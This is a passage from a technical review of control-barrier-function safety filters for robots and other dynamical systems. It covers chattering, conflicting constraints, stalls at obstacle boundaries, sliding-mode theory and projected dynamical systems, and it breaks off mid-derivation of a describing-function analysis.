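In a simulation at 10,000 updates a second, a body with inertia chattered and left the safe set with one oval, but did neither with two. The proof also requires a small safety margin, which could be calculated for two ovals. No margin was large enough for one oval, because the required margin grows with the steepness of the filter's response. At 100 updates a second, the margin for two ovals left the filter without an allowed action. The filter still worked in simulation without the margin, but the theorem no longer applied.

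They then flew a drone in a vertical plane at 60 updates a second, with pitch and thrust as the actions and a position controller that followed an unsafe path. The one-oval and two-oval filters had the same controller, starting point and barrier gain. With one oval, the commands and the drone's motion oscillated and the drone left the safe set, but with two it stayed inside. Neither paper reports statistics over repeated flights, so there is little evidence of how reliably the remedies work. The mechanism has better support, since the theory predicts it and it appeared in two simulations and on two experimental set-ups.

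### Corners

The overlap of two ovals has corners where their edges cross. At such a corner the drone has zero vertical speed, and one constraint forbids upward acceleration while the other forbids downward, so the drone can only hover. If a gust pushed it past the corner, one constraint would require upward acceleration and the other downward, and the filter would have no allowed action.

Corners also cause trouble for filters that enforce one constraint at a time. The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues assumes that at most one constraint is active, so it computes a correction for each constraint separately and applies only the largest.

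Suppose the wall robot is near the corner of a room, 2 cm from wall A and 3 cm from wall B, and the policy moves it 10 cm towards each wall at every step. With γ = 1, the action would carry it 8 cm past A and 7 cm past B. The filter corrects only for A, which has the larger shortfall, so the robot lands exactly on A and 7 cm past B. At the next step B has the larger shortfall, so the filter corrects for B and the robot ends up 10 cm past A. From then on, it is 10 cm past one wall or the other at every step, even with a perfect model. A projection onto both constraints together would put it in the corner, where it would stay.

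The same alternation occurs if a designer merges the constraints into h = min(h₁, h₂), the distance to the nearest wall, because the gradient of this function jumps at the edge where the nearest wall changes. *Non-smooth Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2023) warns of high-frequency switching when the motions on the two sides of such an edge point in opposite directions. It proposes also enforcing neighbouring constraints whose values are within a small tolerance ε of the current one. The filter then accounts for the second wall before the robot reaches the edge, so the action changes less there.

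For rules that combine "and" with "or", *Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves that enforcing every nearly active "and" condition is enough. When alternatives are joined by "or", such as passing a pillar on the left or on the right, the filter enforces only one, since that satisfies the whole condition. *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (2023) instead merges all the constraints into a single smooth function.

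### Constraints that conflict

Enforcing more constraints at once leaves fewer allowed actions, and sometimes none. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) shows that upper and lower limits on several quantities leave at least one allowed action if actions affect those quantities in linearly independent directions, meaning no quantity's direction is a combination of the others. A robot that can move freely in two dimensions satisfies this condition for the four walls of a rectangular room.

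The proof places no bound on the size of the action, so motor limits can still produce a conflict. So can moving walls. Suppose two walls close in on the original robot from the left and the right, each at 0.5 m/s. With α = 2 per second and a as the robot's speed to the right, the two rules are

a − 0.5 ≥ −2·h₁ and −a − 0.5 ≥ −2·h₂

Adding the two inequalities gives h₁ + h₂ ≥ 0.5, so once the gap is narrower than half a metre, no speed satisfies both rules, even though the robot has not touched either wall. With α = 10, the conflict begins only when the gap narrows to 10 cm. The robot's behaviour after that depends on the fallback the programmer chose. If the software passes the nominal action through whenever the solver finds no solution, the command can jump when the robot has little room left.

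### When the corrected action is continuous

Even if an allowed action always exists, the closest one may jump as the state changes. *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* (Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés, 2023) collects the conditions that prevent this. For a projection filter whose constraints are linear in the action and vary smoothly with the state, the most useful is Slater's condition, which requires that some action satisfy every constraint with a margin. The corrected action is then continuous in the state. The robot at rest at the corridor wall fails this condition because every action satisfies the rule with zero margin.

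The safety theorem for CBFs requires a stronger property, Lipschitz continuity. For a single CBF, a relative degree of one everywhere is sufficient under mild smoothness assumptions. Alyaseen and colleagues attribute this result to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016). For several constraints, it is sufficient that the active ones limit the action in linearly independent directions. If the action has only one component, Slater's condition is enough.

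With more components, the closest safe action can change ever more steeply near a state, even when some action always satisfies every constraint with room to spare. The mathematician Stephen Robinson showed this with a counterexample. Mestres and colleagues revisit it and build a system in which two paths start from that state under the same controller. The usual theorem that the system stays in the safe set assumes a unique path, so it doesn't apply.

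*Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity* (Agrawal, Lee and Panagou, 2025) gives a two-constraint example in which the action jumps. The example can be pictured as a robot between two moving walls. The wall in front moves away at 1 m/s, so the robot's forward speed a₁ may be at most 1. The wall behind pushes forward and has a slight tilt x, which requires a₁ + x·a₂ ≥ 1 + x, where a₂ is the sideways speed. The policy commands 2 m/s backwards.

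| Tilt x | Forward speed (m/s) | Sideways speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.99 | −0.03 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

At zero tilt, the two constraints together force the forward speed to be exactly 1 m/s. With any positive tilt up to a third, the robot can satisfy both constraints only by moving sideways at 1 m/s or more. If measurement noise made the tilt flicker around zero, the sideways command would flicker between roughly 0 and 1 m/s.

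Agrawal and colleagues remove the jump by restricting the filter to a ball of actions around a known allowed action that varies smoothly with the state. The ball is as large as the constraints permit, and the filter picks the point in it closest to the nominal action. They prove that the result is Lipschitz continuous and satisfies every constraint. However, the filter may change a nominal action that was already allowed but lay outside the ball. The method also requires finding a smoothly varying allowed action beforehand. Where the constraints leave no room around that action, the ball shrinks to a point and the policy has no influence.

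A system can stay safe even when the action jumps. Jimenez Cortes, Thitsa and Coogan, in *Discontinuous Barrier Functions for Piecewise Continuous Dynamics*, prove safety for barrier functions built from separate pieces, provided the system still follows a unique path. The controller enforces the ordinary rule inside each piece. The system must also never cross from a piece where h is positive into one where h is negative.

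One example amounts to a speed limit that is lowest at one point on a road and rises with distance on both sides. The limit has a kink at that point, so the barrier function derived from it, which also accounts for acceleration, jumps at this seam. It always jumps upwards, because a vehicle that has just passed the point is heading towards a looser limit. The condition at the seam doesn't depend on the control law, so an engineer can check it before the vehicle runs. In simulations of this system and of a wheeled robot, the filter kept both within their limits. The theorem covers only safety. An action that jumps at a seam can still wear out an actuator if the system crosses the seam often.

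## Why does a filtered system sometimes stall at the boundary?

A filter can leave a robot stopped in front of an obstacle that it could drive around, even when the filter has an exact model, a single constraint and a smoothly changing action. This happens when the filter has to remove all of the motion the policy commands.

### The condition for a stall

Take a robot that obeys velocity commands at once, so dx/dt = a, where x is now its position in the plane. It stalls at any point where

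h = 0 and u = δ·∇h for some δ < 0

The gradient ∇h points straight away from the obstacle, so the condition for stalling is that the nominal action points straight at it. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that a CBF filter with one constraint adds no other standstills, as long as the policy alone would reach the goal from every starting point. They also give a version for more general dynamics.

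A stall must lie exactly on the boundary. While the filter is correcting, its rule holds with equality, dh/dt = −α·h. A robot at rest has dh/dt = 0, so h must be zero. Changing the barrier gain α, or choosing a different h for the same safe set, doesn't move the stall.

The robot facing a wall with a gap to its left meets this condition at every point along the wall, so it stops wherever it reaches the wall.

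### A round obstacle

Now suppose the goal is at the origin, a round obstacle of radius 1 m is centred at (3, 0), and the robot comes from the right. The policy commands u = −x, a velocity towards the goal proportional to the distance. At (4, 0) the command is (−4, 0), straight at the obstacle's centre, and the filter reduces it to zero.

To see what happens slightly to one side, let θ be the angle around the obstacle, so that a robot on the boundary is at (3 + cos θ, sin θ). The filter leaves only the part of the command along the boundary, whose direction is (−sin θ, cos θ). This gives

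dθ/dt = sin θ·(3 + cos θ) − cos θ·sin θ = 3 sin θ ≈ 3θ

The stall point at (4, 0) is a saddle, which attracts the robot along one line and repels it in every other direction. Any small deviation from that line grows at a rate of 3 per second, so the robot slides around the obstacle.

Suppose instead that the policy corrects sideways errors five times as fast, with u = (−x₁, −5x₂). It still reaches the goal from everywhere if there is no obstacle. On the boundary,

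dθ/dt = sin θ·(3 + cos θ) − 5·cos θ·sin θ = 3 sin θ − 4·sin θ·cos θ ≈ −θ

Deviations now shrink, so (4, 0) attracts nearby states and the robot stays there. With a general sideways factor k, the rate is 4 − k.

| Sideways factor k | Rate at (4, 0), per second | Stalls on the boundary | Angles from which the robot slides into the stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 1 unstable | None |
| 3 | +1 | 1 unstable | None |
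| 5 | −1 | 1 stable, 2 unstable | Up to 41° either side |
| 10 | −6 | 1 stable, 2 unstable | Up to 71° either side |

Each of these policies moves straight downhill on the function V = ½(x₁² + k·x₂²), which is lowest at the goal. At (4, 0), the level curve of V has curvature k/4 and the obstacle has curvature 1, so the behavior changes at k = 4, where the two are equal. When k < 4, the level curve is flatter than the obstacle, and sliding along the obstacle leads downhill. When k > 4, the level curve bends more sharply, so sliding in either direction leads uphill and the robot is at a local minimum of V along the boundary.

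*A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) derives a general stability test that reduces to such a difference of curvatures when a system has no drift and full control over its motion. A flat wall has no curvature, so a policy that steers towards a goal behind the wall brings the robot to the point opposite the goal and holds it there, even if there is a gap two metres away.

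In 2020, Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada showed in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that stable stalls can appear even in a linear system with one convex obstacle (one without dents). They studied a related controller that drives the system toward the goal instead of correcting a policy's commands.

### Stalls away from the boundary

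That related controller uses a control Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and which some action can always decrease. At every moment, the controller chooses the smallest action that satisfies the CBF rule and decreases V fast enough. These two requirements can conflict, so the one on V is soft, meaning that V may decrease too slowly but this incurs a penalty with weight p.

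Tan and Dimarogonas, in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, worked out where a system under this controller can come to rest. It can stop on the boundary of the safe set or in the interior, but not outside the set. It can stop in the interior because the controller accepts the penalty instead of making full progress. In their example, a robot that drifts away from the goal unless the controller opposes it can come to rest √(2/p) from the goal. A larger p shrinks this distance.

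The stall on the boundary is harder to remove. With an obstacle of radius 2 at (0, 4), the point (0, 6) remained a stall point for every value of p. In another example, a small p removed the stall points in the interior, but the simulated trajectories then ended at two points on the boundary.

Tan and Dimarogonas propose measuring how far the action is from the one chosen by a policy that already reaches the goal, instead of how far it is from zero. This removes the interior standstills and makes the goal attract all nearby states, but the robot can still get stuck at (0, 6).

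### Why one stall always remains

No continuous controller can bring a robot safely around a bounded obstacle from every starting point. Some starting points lead past the obstacle on the left and others on the right, and a robot starting on the line between them passes on neither side. Tan and Dimarogonas trace this result to 1990 work by Koditschek and Rimon. A controller with hysteresis, which stores which side it is taking, can avoid the problem because its command can jump.

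Mestres and colleagues assume that each stall is either stable or a saddle. For a single bounded obstacle in the plane, they prove that saddles outnumber stable stalls by exactly one, so the best possible outcome is a single saddle, as with k = 1. If the safe set is itself a bounded region, such as a room, there are as many saddles as stable stalls, and there may be no stalls at all.

A robot can stall even when no obstacle lies between it and the goal. In one example, the robot is in a round room of radius 3.16 centred at (0, 2), with the goal at the origin. The straight line to the goal is always clear, but the policy takes a wide swing towards it. At (3, 3), the policy commands (9, 3), which points straight at the wall, and the robot settles into a stable stall there.

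Stalls are also more robust where several boundaries meet. At a smooth wall, a command causes a stall only if it points in exactly one direction. In the corner of a room, any command that pushes toward both walls causes one, because the filter removes the components toward each wall. Reis and colleagues prove that a stall is always stable where as many boundaries meet as the state has dimensions, because the robot has no direction left to slide in.

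### Noise

An unstable stall seldom lasts. With k = 1, a deviation of 1 mm grows to a metre along the boundary in about 2.3 seconds, and any real sensor or motor introduces a deviation of that size. The robot would hesitate and then go around. In a simulation without noise, a robot that starts exactly on the axis stays at (4, 0) forever, which can make this kind of stall look worse than it is.

With k = 5, a steady sideways push of 0.1 m/s moves the robot by only about 10 cm, and it slides back when the push ends. The push must exceed 0.27 m/s to free the robot. *Eliminating Persistent Boundary Residence via Matrosov-Type Auxiliary Functions* (Han, Wang and Wang, 2026) points to a classical theorem behind this, which states that an asymptotically stable standstill withstands small disturbances even if they never stop.

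Random noise occasionally adds up to a large push, but the wait can be very long. Suppose the noise alone would move the robot sideways by about 20 cm in one second. Kramers' formula, a standard physics estimate of the time needed to escape a dip, gives an average wait of roughly 20 minutes, or more than 5,000 years with half as much noise.

### Runaways and endless circles

A filter can also prevent a system from reaching its goal even while the system keeps moving. Suppose a robot on a rounded hilltop drifts outwards at a speed equal to its distance x from the top, and its motors add a speed v, so dx/dt = x + v. The policy sets the acceleration dv/dt and would normally bring the robot back to the top. The filter enforces v ≥ −1. Once the robot is more than 1 m from the top, it drifts outwards faster than the filter allows the motors to bring it back, so it never returns, even though it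 always satisfies the constraint.

This example is an instance of a theorem by Mestres and colleagues. For every linear system with fewer actuators than state variables, some straight-edged constraint makes trajectories grow without bound whatever the controller, so a better filter would not help. If the constraint boundary is bounded, as with a single obstacle, a large enough barrier gain keeps the robot within a bounded region for any bounded set of starting points.

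The other possibility is a limit cycle, a closed path that the system repeats forever. Mestres and colleagues prove that a large enough barrier gain rules out limit cycles in systems with two state variables. They also construct a system with three state variables that has a limit cycle no choice of gain or h removes. In this example, the obstacle is a sphere of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0), and the policy rotates the state around the first axis while pulling it towards that axis and the goal. Under the filter, the state can travel around a circle on the sphere once every 6.3 seconds.

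A real system would not stay on that circle, because by the same linearization as before, a small deviation along the surface grows at a rate of 4.2 per second. This growth carries the state either to a stable stall at (3, 0, 0) or around the sphere. The example therefore shows that filters can create limit cycles in continuous time, but it doesn't show a system getting trapped in one.

### Slow creeping

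A low barrier gain can make a moving robot look stalled. If the robot starts 50 cm from a wall and its goal is 5 cm from the wall, the filter limits its speed to α·h, where α is the gain and h is the distance to the wall. The trip then takes at least ln(10)/α seconds, which is 1.2 seconds with α = 2 per second and 23 seconds with α = 0.1 per second. Near the end of the slower trip, the robot moves at about 5 mm per second.

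Mestres and colleagues give a way to distinguish a stalled robot from one that is creeping toward its goal. At a stall, the barrier gain α affects only how fast the system approaches the boundary, not whether the stall exists or is stable. An engineer can therefore raise α in simulation and see where the robot ends up. A creeping robot will reach the goal sooner, while a stalled one will sooner reach the same point away from the goal.

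This also limits what gain tuning can achieve. Reis and colleagues describe a learning method that predicts how long a robot will be stuck and adjusts the gain while the robot runs. Where these theorems apply, such a method can shorten creeping or change the robot's path so that it misses the stall point, but it can't remove the stall point.

### Remedies and their costs

The support for the remedies below consists mainly of proofs and small simulations with hand-written policies.

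Changing the policy can make a stable stall unstable. In the obstacle example, any sideways factor below 4 does this. Mestres and colleagues recommend designing the policy so that only one saddle remains. The policy's rate of convergence to the goal doesn't predict whether it has a stable stall, because for any pair of convergence rates they can construct one policy with a stable stall and another without. They also give a dented obstacle and a system with one actuator for which every linear policy has a stable stall at the same point. Engineers can retrain a neural network policy instead, although a filter may weaken the learning signal at the boundary.

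Changing the filter's cost function can prevent some stalls. The projection filter normally penalizes corrections equally in every direction. In *On the relationship between control barrier functions and projected dynamical systems*, Delimpaltadakis and Heemels (2023) instead weight the directions to match a function that the policy is known to decrease. They argue that the filtered system then reaches the goal without stalls or limit cycles if the safe set is convex, the system has full control over its motion, and the barrier gain is large enough. In their simulation, the system reached the goal with the matched weights, but with different weights it stalled at a stable point, (−2.985, 2.777).

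The region around an obstacle is not convex, so that argument doesn't cover it, but the method can still help there. In the example with k = 5, the matched filter minimizes (a₁ − u₁)² + (a₂ − u₂)²/5, which penalizes sideways corrections less. Near (4, 0), the ordinary filter adds a sideways speed of 4θ to the policy's −5θ, for a total of −θ. The weighted filter adds 20θ, for a total of +15θ, and the robot slides away quickly. However, this filter changes the policy's sideways commands more than safety requires.

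Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada added a constraint to their controller that prevents stalls on the boundary, in effect by rotating V around the goal. The method covers a single convex obstacle. Tan and Dimarogonas object that Reis and colleagues only assume that some action always satisfies all the constraints together.

Wang, Margellos and Papachristodoulou (2024) address this conflict by designing h and V together in *Safe and Stable Filter Design Using a Relaxed Compatibitlity Control Barrier–Lyapunov Condition*. Their filter always has an allowed action, has no standstills in the interior of the safe set, and does not need a policy that already reaches the goal. The method applies to systems and safe sets that polynomials can describe. They note that full agreement between h and V may be impossible around a bounded obstacle, so stalls on its boundary can remain.

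A new h for the same safe set changes nothing, so the designer has to change the set itself or the space in which the filter works. In the example with k = 5, the filter could treat the obstacle as an ellipse that extends 2 m from the centre along the robot's line of approach and 1 m to each side. The stall then moves to (5, 0) and becomes unstable, because the ellipse has curvature 2 there and the level curve of V has curvature 1. This takes up about 3 m² of usable floor. Reis and colleagues describe a more general method that maps irregular obstacles to spheres in an artificial "ball world", where the spheres move out of the robot's way.

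A safety margin does not have this effect. It only moves the resting place away from the boundary, as it did at the flat wall.

Han and colleagues add a circulation constraint, which makes the robot move around the obstacle whenever it is close to the boundary. In their simplest simulation, the angle around the obstacle has to increase by 0.8 radians per second at the boundary, and the requirement fades with distance. A robot without motor limits can always satisfy both constraints, because the safety constraint limits motion towards the obstacle while the circulation constraint requires motion along it.

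The remedy also works on a simulated wheeled robot whose actions set its forward speed and turning rate. Turning does not immediately change the robot's distance to the obstacle, so the ordinary filter limits only the speed, and several trajectories ended at the boundary. With the added constraint, the robot had to turn, and it reached the goal.

Their theorem limits how long each stay near the boundary can last. Suppose some smooth function of the state always lies between −M and M, and changes at a rate of at least η while the system is near the boundary. The system must then leave within 2M/η seconds, because otherwise the function would exceed its limits. The angle in the simplest simulation doesn't quite meet this condition, since it jumps from π to −π once per lap, so a robot could satisfy the added constraint by circling the obstacle forever. In the simulation, the robot escapes because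 the policy pulls it away once it reaches the side facing the goal.

Forced circulation can also send a robot the long way around. In the example with k = 5, a robot 60° to one side of the stall point would get past the obstacle without forced circulation. If the required rotation is in the opposite direction, the filter turns the robot back through (4, 0) and around the other side. The theorem also allows the system to return to the boundary after leaving it, so a robot that no longer stalls may still leave the boundary and return repeatedly.

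## What does sliding-mode theory say about motion along a boundary?

A switching filter has only two available actions at the edge of the region where it intervenes, and it alternates between them if the policy keeps driving the system back into that region. Long before safety filters existed, control theorists analysed this kind of motion in relay systems, whose controllers can output only two values, like a thermostat that turns a heater on or off.

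The state of a relay system can reach the line where the relay switches and then move along it while the relay flips back and forth. Engineers generally considered these sliding modes the main threat to a control system until Vadim Utkin and Stanislav Emelyanov began to create them on purpose, according to *Vadim I. Utkin*, a biography by Moscow's Institute of Control Sciences. The two received the Lenin Prize for this research in 1972. Their method belongs to variable-structure control, which switches between control laws depending on the state. Emelyanov introduced variable-structure control in the 1960s, according to *Some Reflections on Sliding Mode Designs in Control Systems* (Ortega, Fang and Romero, 2025). The method is now common in electric drives and power converters, according to *The people behind feedback and machines* (2026).

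### The relay law

Let σ be a quantity that the controller should bring to zero. For a switching filter, σ is h minus the value of h at which the filter switches, and the states where σ = 0 form the switching surface. Pérez-Ventura (2025), in *The Bode Plots for Sliding-Mode Control Design*, starts from the simplest case:

dσ/dt = f − u, where u = ρ·sign(σ)

Here f is an unknown disturbance that never exceeds L in size, and the relay outputs either +ρ or −ρ. If ρ is larger than L, σ moves towards zero from both sides at a speed of at least ρ − L. This is the reaching condition, so σ reaches zero within |σ(0)|/(ρ − L) seconds. With ρ = 5, L = 1 and σ(0) = 1, that takes at most a quarter of a second. The method is appealing largely because the controller needs only the bound L, not a model of f.

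### Averaging over the switches

An ordinary differential equation doesn't determine what happens once σ reaches zero, because the velocity jumps there. *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (Cortés, 2009) illustrates the problem with a brick on a ramp. If friction is strong enough, a sliding brick stops and stays still. In the standard equation, however, friction depends on the sign of the brick's velocity and is zero when the velocity is zero, so gravity should set the stationary brick moving again. No smooth solution of the equation matches what the brick does.

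The mathematician Aleksei Filippov solved this by allowing, at the surface, every weighted average of the velocities on its two sides. Three things can then happen:

- If both velocities cross the surface in the same direction, the state passes through.
- If both point towards the surface, some average points along it, and the state follows that average. This is the sliding mode.
- If both point away, the state can leave on either side or stay, so the starting point doesn't determine the path.

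Cortés shows that the last case cannot occur if the surface and the velocities on each side are smooth and, at every point of the surface, at least one of the two velocities points across it. A switching filter whose backup always moves away from the constraint satisfies the condition on directions.

Utkin solves for the control value that would hold σ at zero, called the equivalent control. In the relay example, setting dσ/dt = 0 gives u = f. The relay never outputs this value, but its rapid switching produces it on average. In a simulation by Pérez-Ventura with a constant disturbance of 1, the relay switched between +5 and −5, and the average control was 0.9994.

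Filippov's and Utkin's constructions give the same motion when there is a single relay and the velocity depends linearly on the control. With several relays, the solutions can depend on the exact definition used. *Discontinuous integro-differential equations and sliding mode control* (2025) gives an example with two relays on the same signal in which two versions of Utkin's definition allow different solutions.

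### A switching filter slides on average

Suppose the policy drives the wall robot towards the wall at speed c, and the backup moves it away at speed b. Then h falls at rate c when the robot is farther from the wall than the switching surface, and rises at rate b when it is closer. Both velocities point towards the surface, so the robot enters a sliding mode.

Let w be the share of time for which the policy has control. The distance to the wall stays level on average when w·c = (1 − w)·b, which gives

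w = b/(b + c)

With c = 1 m/s and b = 0.5 m/s, w is one third. This matches the cycle in the first section, where the robot took one step forward for every two steps back. The robot's average velocity is zero, so from a distance it looks stalled, even though its motors keep reversing.

If the policy instead drives the robot toward the wall at an angle, the robot also moves along the wall at 0.6 m/s while the policy has control. The backup still reverses straight away from the wall. The policy has control a third of the time, so the robot slides along the wall at an average of 0.2 m/s.

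The robot's speed along the wall also depends on the backup. If the backup retraces the robot's path at half speed, it moves the robot 0.5 m/s away from the wall and 0.3 m/s back along it. The average speed along the wall is then (1/3)·0.6 − (2/3)·0.3 = 0, so the robot stalls even though the policy never steers it straight at the wall. In general, a robot under a switching filter stalls wherever the backup's velocity points exactly opposite to the policy's. A backup that retraces the path therefore stalls the robot at every point of the wall, although it seems a cautious choice.

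Published filters put the surface in different places. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes a switching filter that predicts one step ahead, as the wall robot's does. The least restrictive filter in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) intervenes only when the system is on the boundary of the states from which it could no longer avoid a violation.

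A backup controller can keep the state moving along the switching surface instead of steering it away, as in *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013). With exact arithmetic, the filter then doesn't chatter if the disturbance is absent or always the worst possible. Other disturbances can still push the state alternately inward and outward, making the filter switch back and forth.

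### A projection filter slides without switching

A projection filter that acts only at the wall would let the robot arrive at full speed, then remove only the part of its velocity that points into the wall. On the angled approach, the robot would keep its full 0.6 m/s along the wall, three times its average speed in that direction under the switching filter.

Mathematicians call this a projected dynamical system. Inside the safe set, the state follows the nominal velocity v. On the boundary, it follows the velocity closest to v among those that do not lead out of the set:

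dx/dt = v − min(0, ∇h·v)·∇h/|∇h|²

The robot's velocity jumps once, when it reaches the boundary. While v points outwards, the filter then supplies exactly the correction needed to keep the robot there, without any alternation, much as a floor pushes up on a box with a force equal to the box's weight. The robot leaves the boundary when v points inwards.

*Analysis of explicit and implicit discrete-time equivalent-control based sliding mode controllers* (2013) expresses the sliding motion of a linear system as the original motion multiplied by a matrix that projects it onto the surface. The equivalent control of a relay that pushes at right angles to the wall is therefore the same as the projection filter's correction, and both systems slide at the same speed. The switching filter slides more slowly because switching to the backup also removes the policy's motion along the wall.

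Economists and engineers have long used projected systems to study markets and traffic networks. In control, the projection often applies to the controller's internal state. *Control Barrier Functions in Motion Control* (2026), for example, describes controllers for precision machines in which the projection doesn't change the machine's dynamics.

### The convergence theorem

A CBF filter begins to correct before the system reaches the boundary, so its paths differ from those of the projected system. *Continuous Approximations of Projected Dynamical Systems via Control Barrier Functions* (Delimpaltadakis, Cortés and Heemels, 2024) proves that the difference disappears as the barrier gain α goes to infinity. The convergence is uniform, so for any tolerance, a large enough α keeps the two paths within that tolerance of each other throughout a fixed, finite period.

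The theorem assumes the following:

- The safe set is nonempty, closed and bounded.
- The gradient of h is locally Lipschitz and is not zero anywhere on the boundary.
- A small h means that the boundary is near. Formally, some increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 bounds the distance to the boundary.
- The nominal velocity is locally Lipschitz in the state.
- The filter can set the velocity of the constrained state directly, in every direction.

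The constrained state may also drive a second system, such as a machine under a controller with limits. The second system's velocity must then be locally Lipschitz too, and the combined state must stay in a bounded region. If that velocity is merely continuous, the theorem guarantees convergence only for a subsequence of gains.

The filter acts only where α·h is at most the speed at which the nominal motion would reduce h, so a larger α confines the corrections to a thinner band along the boundary. Within this band, the correction is close to the one that the projected system would apply at the nearest boundary point, and the difference shrinks to zero as α grows. Delimpaltadakis and Heemels had already shown this for a single system in their 2023 paper. The proof in the 2024 paper adds a bound on the size of the corrections. With that bound, general results on differential inclusions imply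 that similar velocities produce similar paths.

The filter acts on the wall robot within c/α of the wall. The gap between the two paths is largest when the projected robot touches the wall, while the CBF-filtered robot is still c/(e·α) away, where e ≈ 2.718. The table uses c = 1 m/s.

| Barrier gain α (per second) | Width of the band | Largest gap between the paths | Longest control step for a smooth approach |
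|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 cm | 18 cm | 500 ms |
| 10 | 10 cm | 3.7 cm | 100 ms |
| 100 | 1 cm | 3.7 mm | 10 ms |

Inside the band, the correction rises steadily from zero at the outer edge to c at the wall. Designers of relay controllers often replace the relay's jump with a similar steep slope, called a boundary layer, which normally covers both sides of the surface. A CBF filter already has such a layer, and the part that holds the robot back lies entirely on the safe side.

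The last column comes from the condition α·T ≤ 1 in the section on overshoot. Because of this condition, a digital filter with a fixed step T can't follow the theorem to the limit. The thinnest band that still gives a smooth approach is c·T wide, the distance the robot covers in one step.

Delimpaltadakis and colleagues tested the approximation in two simulations. In one, a controller steered a small linear system to an optimum while keeping its input within ±0.6, and the CBF and projected versions converged to the same point. In the other, the controller regulated a power inverter that imitates a synchronous generator. With α = 100 and α = 300, the controller's state followed paths almost indistinguishable from those of the projected version.

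In both simulations, the constrained quantity was the state of a controller, which software can change at will. The position of a robot with inertia doesn't satisfy the last assumption, because a motor can't change the robot's velocity instantly. The theorem also doesn't cover an h with a kink, such as the distance to the nearest of two walls. The result explains why a projection filter need not chatter, but it doesn't guarantee smooth behaviour on a particular machine.

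### Where the chattering comes from

An ideal sliding mode switches infinitely fast and keeps σ at exactly zero. Real systems can't do this, which Pérez-Ventura attributes to sampling, time delays, hysteresis, and unmodeled sensor or actuator dynamics.

The effect of sampling follows from the wall example. Suppose a sample finds the robot just outside the switching surface. The policy keeps control for the whole step, and the robot ends up almost c·T beyond the surface. If a sample finds it just inside, the backup carries it almost b·T out again. The total swing is therefore at most

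(b + c)·T

or 15 cm for the wall robot with T = 0.1 s. In the first section it swung only 10 cm, because steps of 10 cm forward and 5 cm back repeat the same three positions. With speeds that don't form a simple ratio, the robot eventually comes as close as one likes to both ends of the 15 cm range.

The wall robot's filter switches 10 cm in front of the wall. A filter that switched at the wall could let the robot go up to 10 cm too far.

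Faster sampling reduces the swing in proportion, but the command still jumps by 1.5 m/s each time, and it jumps more often. Pérez-Ventura simulated a nearly ideal relay with steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The error stayed within six times the step length, which fits the derivation above, since the maximum speed was 6 (5 from the relay plus 1 from the disturbance). The command still jumped between +5 and −5 thousands of times a second.

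If commands take effect after a delay of τ seconds, the robot continues in the wrong direction for up to T + τ, and the bound on the swing grows to (b + c)·(T + τ). A delay of 0.1 s doubles the bound to 30 cm.

Predictive filters can also act like a backup controller that backs away from the boundary, even though they are designed to change the policy's action as little as possible. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that their filter's safe input may move the system against the direction of the policy's action. Such a correction removes more than the forbidden part of the motion.

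### Choosing the control for the end of the step

Sampling alone doesn't have to cause chattering. An ordinary digital relay sets its output from the sign of σ at the start of a step. An implicit controller instead uses a control that is consistent with σ at the end of the step. If σ can reach zero within the step, the controller applies the value between −ρ and +ρ that brings it there, and the switching stops. Zapf, Andritsch and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit discretization of PID-like sliding-mode control with third-order output accuracy*, credit the idea to Acary and Brogliato (2010).

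A projection filter with γ = 1 and an exact model does the same when it corrects an action that would cross the wall, because it selects the action that makes h zero at the next step. It can therefore halt the robot with the same 0.1 s steps at which the switching filter chatters.

Both methods depend on the prediction. Zapf and colleagues study a system in which the action sets a body's acceleration. They show that their earlier implicit controller couldn't remove a constant disturbance d, so the body came to rest T²·d away from its target. The wall robot on a sloping floor had the same kind of fault, settling 5 mm past the boundary. The new controller uses its measurements to calculate the average disturbance over the previous step, then cancels it. After a finite number of steps, it removes a constant disturbance exactly.

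Zapf and colleagues prove that if the disturbance changes by up to Δ per second, no controller with the same measurements can guarantee a lasting position error below 7·Δ·T³/24. The proof constructs two disturbances that produce identical measurements up to a certain sample and then diverge, so any single choice of control is wrong for at least one of them. With T = 0.1 s and Δ = 1 m/s³, the limit is about 0.3 mm. These results assume noise-free measurements and an actuator that responds instantly.

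### Predicting the swing with describing functions

Actuators usually respond late. *Experimental Benchmarking of Energy-saving Sub-Optimal Sliding Mode Control* (2024) notes that a first-order lag with time constant μ often describes the combined delay of sensors and actuators. *Design and Application of Energy-saving Sub-Optimal Sliding Mode Control* (2025) concludes that chattering in real sliding modes appears unavoidable, though engineers can reduce it.

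The describing-function method estimates how large and how fast the oscillation will be. It assumes that σ is a sine wave with amplitude A and frequency ω. The relay turns this wave into a square wave of height ρ, whose main sine component has amplitude 4ρ/π. For that component, the relay acts like an amplifier with gain

N = 4ρ/(π·A)

The gain rises without limit as the swing gets smaller, unlike that of a control law with a finite slope. An oscillation can sustain itself if the wave comes back with the same size and timing after a trip through the relay, the actuator and the machine. This requirement is called harmonic balance:

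N·W(jω) = −1

where W(jω) describes how the actuator and machine together change the size and timing of a sine wave with frequency ω.

Pérez-Ventura applied the method to an actuator that behaves like two lags in a row, each with time constant μ. The machine adds up the actuator's output over time, which delays the wave by a quarter of a cycle. The two lags must supply another quarter, an eighth each, and this happens at ω = 1/μ. At that frequency, the actuator and machine multiply the wave's size by μ/2. Harmonic balance then gives

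ω = 1/μ and A = 2·ρ·μ/π

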